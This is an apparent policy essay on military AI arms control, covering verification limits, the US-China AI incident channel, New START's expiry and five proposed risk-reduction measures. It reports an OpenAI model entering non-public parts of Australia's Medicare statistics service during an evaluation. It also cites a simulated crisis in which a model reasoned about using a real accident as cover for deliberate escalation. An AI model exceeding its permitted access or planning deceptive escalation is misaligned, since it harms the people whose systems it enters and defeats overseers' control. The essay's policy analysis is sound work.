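Rivals that don't yet trust a sealed box around a chip will find it even harder to check each other's military software. Arms control has worked best where each side could count what the other had. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Each told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors could visit a base, pick a missile and count its warheads. Inspectors can't count programs this way. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images may differ only slightly from software that finds illegal logging, and engineers can copy it in seconds and change it the day after an inspection.

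### What an inspection would give away

An inspector could test a program that finds missile launchers by running it on pictures of them, but would then learn what it misses. If it mistook a certain kind of netting for forest, the inspector's country would use that netting to hide its launchers. This would help crisis stability, because a government that knows how to hide its missiles has less reason to fire them early. But the program's owner would refuse the test, because it would reveal how to evade the program. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020), which Perry World House cites in its discussion of obstacles, describes the general problem that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also help an enemy plan an attack. Guarantees built into chips would reveal less, but can't show what a program is for.

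Without inspections, a state may take years to notice that its rival has cheated, and the length of that delay can determine whether cheating benefits the rival. In a simple model using the usual scores for an AI race, a state gets 3 points a year if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races alone, and it values each year at 80% of the year before. A state that secretly breaks an agreement gains 1 point a year until its rival finds out, then loses 1 point a year because both are racing. If the rival finds out after three years, the cheater loses slightly more than it gains, but if the rival takes four years, the cheater comes out ahead. In 2021, analysts used commercial satellite images to find China's new missile silos while they were still being built, but they could not have found a better algorithm that way.

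### Keeping options open

Governments also don't know yet which military uses of AI they will want, so they want to stay flexible. Perry World House lists this among the obstacles to agreement, along with the pace of change and the role of private companies. Countries that expect to lead have little reason to accept limits now, and those that are behind would rather catch up first.

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn, in which governments want responsible limits but not ones that bind them without also binding their adversaries. Delegates also said that some countries hesitated to sign joint texts because relations between the United States and its European allies were tense and it was unclear where they were heading.

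The prisoner's dilemma explains at most part of why diplomacy has gone no further. In such a dilemma, each side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does. That could be true of a limit on software that finds missile launchers, but it isn't true of most of the Pathways to Action, because a country that tests its weapons properly benefits even if its enemies don't test theirs. Signing would have constrained governments very little, since the text is non-binding and mostly invites states to consider measures. The governments that stayed out probably had other objections, perhaps to the forum or to the precedent.

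In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, AsiaOne reported. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together", she said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

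China's stated position comes closer to addressing first-strike incentives than any REAIM text does. In a position paper of December 2021, it called on major powers in particular not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and to keep AI from damaging strategic balance and stability. This principle suits the weaker of two rivals, and China has not said which of its own systems it would give up. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has also long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones.

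Russia maintains that existing international law already covers military AI, and it prefers the expert group in Geneva, where it can block consensus. India has endorsed none of the three REAIM texts. In 2023 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and argued that the Geneva group was the right forum. Its position is also strategic, because it has to deter both Pakistan and China, and a limit that seemed fair between India and Pakistan could leave India weaker against China.

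### Many signatories and few rivals

The organisers of REAIM wanted as many signatures as possible, and dozens of governments can agree on training and legal review. But the specific fears that matter are between pairs of countries, such as what China thinks American satellites can see, and neither country would discuss those at a meeting with 83 other countries.

Two hostile states can sometimes reach a more specific agreement on their own. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites. The exchanges continued after the four days of fighting in May 2025.

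The larger nuclear powers used to engage in much more arms control diplomacy. New START expired in February 2026, during the A Coruña summit. Perry World House attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries that the US arsenal might be too small as China's grows. The treaty had been failing since 2020, when inspections stopped, and they never resumed. In May 2026 the five-yearly review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without consensus, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March that France would enlarge its arsenal, and in July China tested a missile over the Pacific, its second such test in two years.

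Diplomats therefore have very little nuclear arms control to which they could add AI. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nobody can win a nuclear war or should fight one. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. According to Reuters, Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) was scathing about it, partly because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same vow 41 years earlier.

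### The defence of non-binding texts

The history of that vow partly supports both sides of the argument over non-binding texts. Reagan and Gorbachev made it in November 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. The five oldest nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and announced it was raising the alert level of its nuclear forces.

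Defenders of these texts can say that diplomats finish them quickly, no parliament has to ratify them, and officials who meet to write one may keep a later crisis from escalating. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing made a similar case for the working-level contacts the United States and China agreed on in September. Wang thought they might make stability depend less on the two presidents.

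The best precedent is a document that 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, adopted in Stockholm in 1986. It was not a treaty, but the states promised 42 days' notice of any military exercise with at least 13,000 troops and accepted inspections on the ground. A text without legal force can therefore still let a nervous government find out what its neighbour is doing. The REAIM texts are weak mainly because they contain no comparably specific notice requirement or right of inspection, and making them legally binding would not change this.

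Perry World House argues that the obstacles to agreement on AI are real but "frequently overstated". On this view, the pace at which militaries can absorb AI is what matters for reducing risk, and it is much slower than the pace at which AI improves, because militaries must first change their training, doctrine and routines. An agreement reached now would therefore apply to capabilities that take years to settle. The role of companies also helps, because commercial testing practices are already partly public and negotiators could refer to them without exposing a secret programme.

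The argument works well for nuclear command and warning, where AI has been a lower priority even at the Pentagon. It works less well where a military has already done the slow work of adoption. Once analysts use a system like Maven every day, a better model can reach them in a software update. Rivals also react to what they believe, so a planner in Beijing who reads that American software has improved will worry before the Pentagon has trained anybody to use it. And a company's AI agent can break into a foreign network even if no military has adopted it.

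### The September 2026 agreement

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the channel seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version from a White House fact sheet.

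| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | They "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |

The difference between "AI" and "super intelligence" (SI) may only reflect Trump's preferred wording. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never does. The difference would matter if officials took SI to mean only the most advanced general models. A drone that strayed because of a small navigation program would then count as an incident under the Chinese text but not under the English one.

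Neither text defines an incident or mentions weapons. Separately, below its eight numbered points, the Chinese ministry says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum "on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible".

Neither measure appears to be operating yet. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Disagreements inside the American administration were also slowing work on the military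 memorandum, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in the Russian magazine *Profil* (Tserkovny, 2026). The negotiators hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit, but neither government seems to have announced a signing there. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A hotline is useful only if the other side is willing to answer. The US and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call and his Chinese counterpart declined.

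### A breach in Australia

Such a channel would have to handle incidents like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

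Australia is a close American ally, and its officials could have telephoned Washington at any time that summer. The gap was between the company and the governments, since officials can share over a hotline only what they know. A channel of the kind Bessent described might have gone unused anyway, because an intrusion that exposed no patient records may not count as "serious".

If the agent had wandered into a Chinese military network and Chinese engineers had found it first, they would have seen commands arriving from American data centres. If Chinese officials had then asked Washington about it, the Americans would truthfully have said that they knew nothing, but they would have given the same answer if their own spies had done it.

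A channel could even make this worse. Suppose the Chinese officials start by assuming that an intrusion is equally likely to be a stray agent or a deliberate attack. They expect the Americans to report 60% of stray agents before anyone discovers them, and to send a false report as cover for 10% of deliberate attacks. Their estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack then falls to 14% if a report has arrived and rises to 69% if none has. These estimates are reasonable as long as the Americans report most stray agents. But if companies take two months to tell their own government, nearly every stray agent will arrive without a report, and China will treat the lack of a report as evidence of an attack. The two governments should therefore not promise prompt warnings until they can make their companies deliver them.

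### Notice, attribution and speed

To give notice in time, each government would need a law requiring developers to report within hours when an agent gets into a system it should not be in. The governments would also need to agree on a threshold for giving notice. Christopher LaRoche argues in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A sensible threshold would depend more on where the agent went than on the damage it did. An agent that reads one file on a missile-warning network does less harm than one that crashes a hospital's website, but it is far more likely to start a war.

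Attribution is easier if the side that caused the incident contacts the victim first. Its message could include details that only the operator would have, such as when the agent started and which addresses it used, and the victim could check them against its own logs. A match would show whose agent it was, but not that the incident was unintended. In Payne's simulated crises, one model's reasoning included the idea of using a real accident as cover for deliberate escalation. The operator could offer some further evidence by shutting the agent down while the victim watched the intrusion stop.

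Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models, which leaves out a common case. Anyone can download and run the best Chinese open models. If a criminal in a third country uses one to attack an American power company, the Chinese government may have nothing to report and no way to stop the attack.

How quickly a message must arrive depends on the target. A day would be soon enough for a statistics portal, but a message about an early-warning network would have to arrive within the few minutes leaders have to decide whether to believe an alarm. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could make a similar promise covering AI agents, which would give their channel one narrow case in which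 both sides knew exactly what to report.

### Five proposals

Specialists have proposed more than a hotline. None of the five measures in the table would limit software that finds missiles.

| Measure | Main risk it would reduce | Could a rival check compliance? | Who has backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on automated launch | A nuclear attack that no human ordered | No | The Global Commission on military AI; in a weaker form, the 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23 |
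| Fail-safe reviews | False warnings and accidental launches | No | The Nuclear Threat Initiative; the US Congress, for American forces |
| Shared testing standards | Malfunctions | The methods, but not the software in use | Bessent, for talks with China |
| Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft | Provocations at sea and in the air | Mostly | Analysts at the Center for a New American Security |
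| Pledge not to interfere with nuclear command | Fear of losing the ability to retaliate | Only the victim could, and perhaps too late | American and Chinese specialists, but no pair of nuclear rivals |

A ban on automated launch should be the easiest to negotiate, because governments have disavowed the idea fairly readily, though Perry World House notes that they have made no formal commitment. Outsiders could not tell whether a person or a machine would send Russia's final launch order, so the ban would do little to reassure a suspicious rival. It would be more useful against the coercion that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. A leader who wants to frighten NATO with an automatic launch system has to announce it, and the announcement would prove that the leader had violated the ban.

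In a fail-safe review, a country has independent experts search its own nuclear weapons, warning systems and command links for ways in which an error, a hacker or a piece of software could lead to a launch. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and in 2021 Congress ordered another. No rival has to check compliance, because a government that finds a fault in its own warning system is safer whatever other countries do. This makes fail-safe reviews the most practical of the five measures, and a country could start one immediately. Their weakness is that the experts might certify that a country will never launch by mistake without asking whether its new drones will make a neighbour launch. The reviewers could easily consider that question too.

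Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes points out that China's summary of the agreement did not list this subject. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information. In the 1960s American officials publicised the electronic locks on their nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install similar ones. Sharing testing methods is riskier because a lock only prevents a launch, while methods that make a rival's warning software more reliable could also improve the software it uses to find submarines. The two countries could reduce that risk by starting with tests for false alarms.

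The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the American and Soviet navies is a good model for rules on uncrewed craft. It set rules for how captains should behave near each other's ships, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. In 2021 the Center for a New American Security proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Such an agreement could set minimum distances, require craft to signal that nobody is aboard, and specify what happens to a drone that one navy finds in the water. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea while the ship operating it was nearby, and China returned the drone five days later. The two countries had no rules for this, and they settled it peacefully because relations were fairly calm.

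Compliance would be visible on the surface, because a drone that comes too close appears on the other ship's radar, but much less visible underwater, where the most dangerous encounters would happen. The Center also suggested declaring some areas off limits to autonomous systems. Such a zone around the waters where missile submarines patrol would protect second-strike capability more than anything else on the list, but the country asking for it would have to reveal roughly where its submarines are. China and Russia might accept that, because they are already known to keep theirs near their own coasts.

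A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command systems would most directly address the pressure to strike first. In the earlier example, a threat to command posts raised S to 160 and cut the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. The threshold would return to 0.8 if the threatened state fully believed the pledge, and to about 0.62 if it only half believed it, which would put S at 130. In New START, each side made a narrower pledge not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance, but that pledge lapsed with the treaty.

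Spying makes the pledge hard to keep. Every nuclear power wants to know how its rivals would order a launch, but breaking into a command network to read messages takes much the same tools as breaking in to block them, so the victim can't tell which the intruder intends. The pledge would therefore have to forbid all intrusion, including by AI agents acting without orders, which intelligence services would oppose. It would also need a list of the systems it protects. India and Pakistan can exchange lists of nuclear facilities because most of the sites are already known. A list of command posts would become a list of targets if the pledge failed, so a cautious government might name only its early-warning radars and satellites, which its rival can already see.
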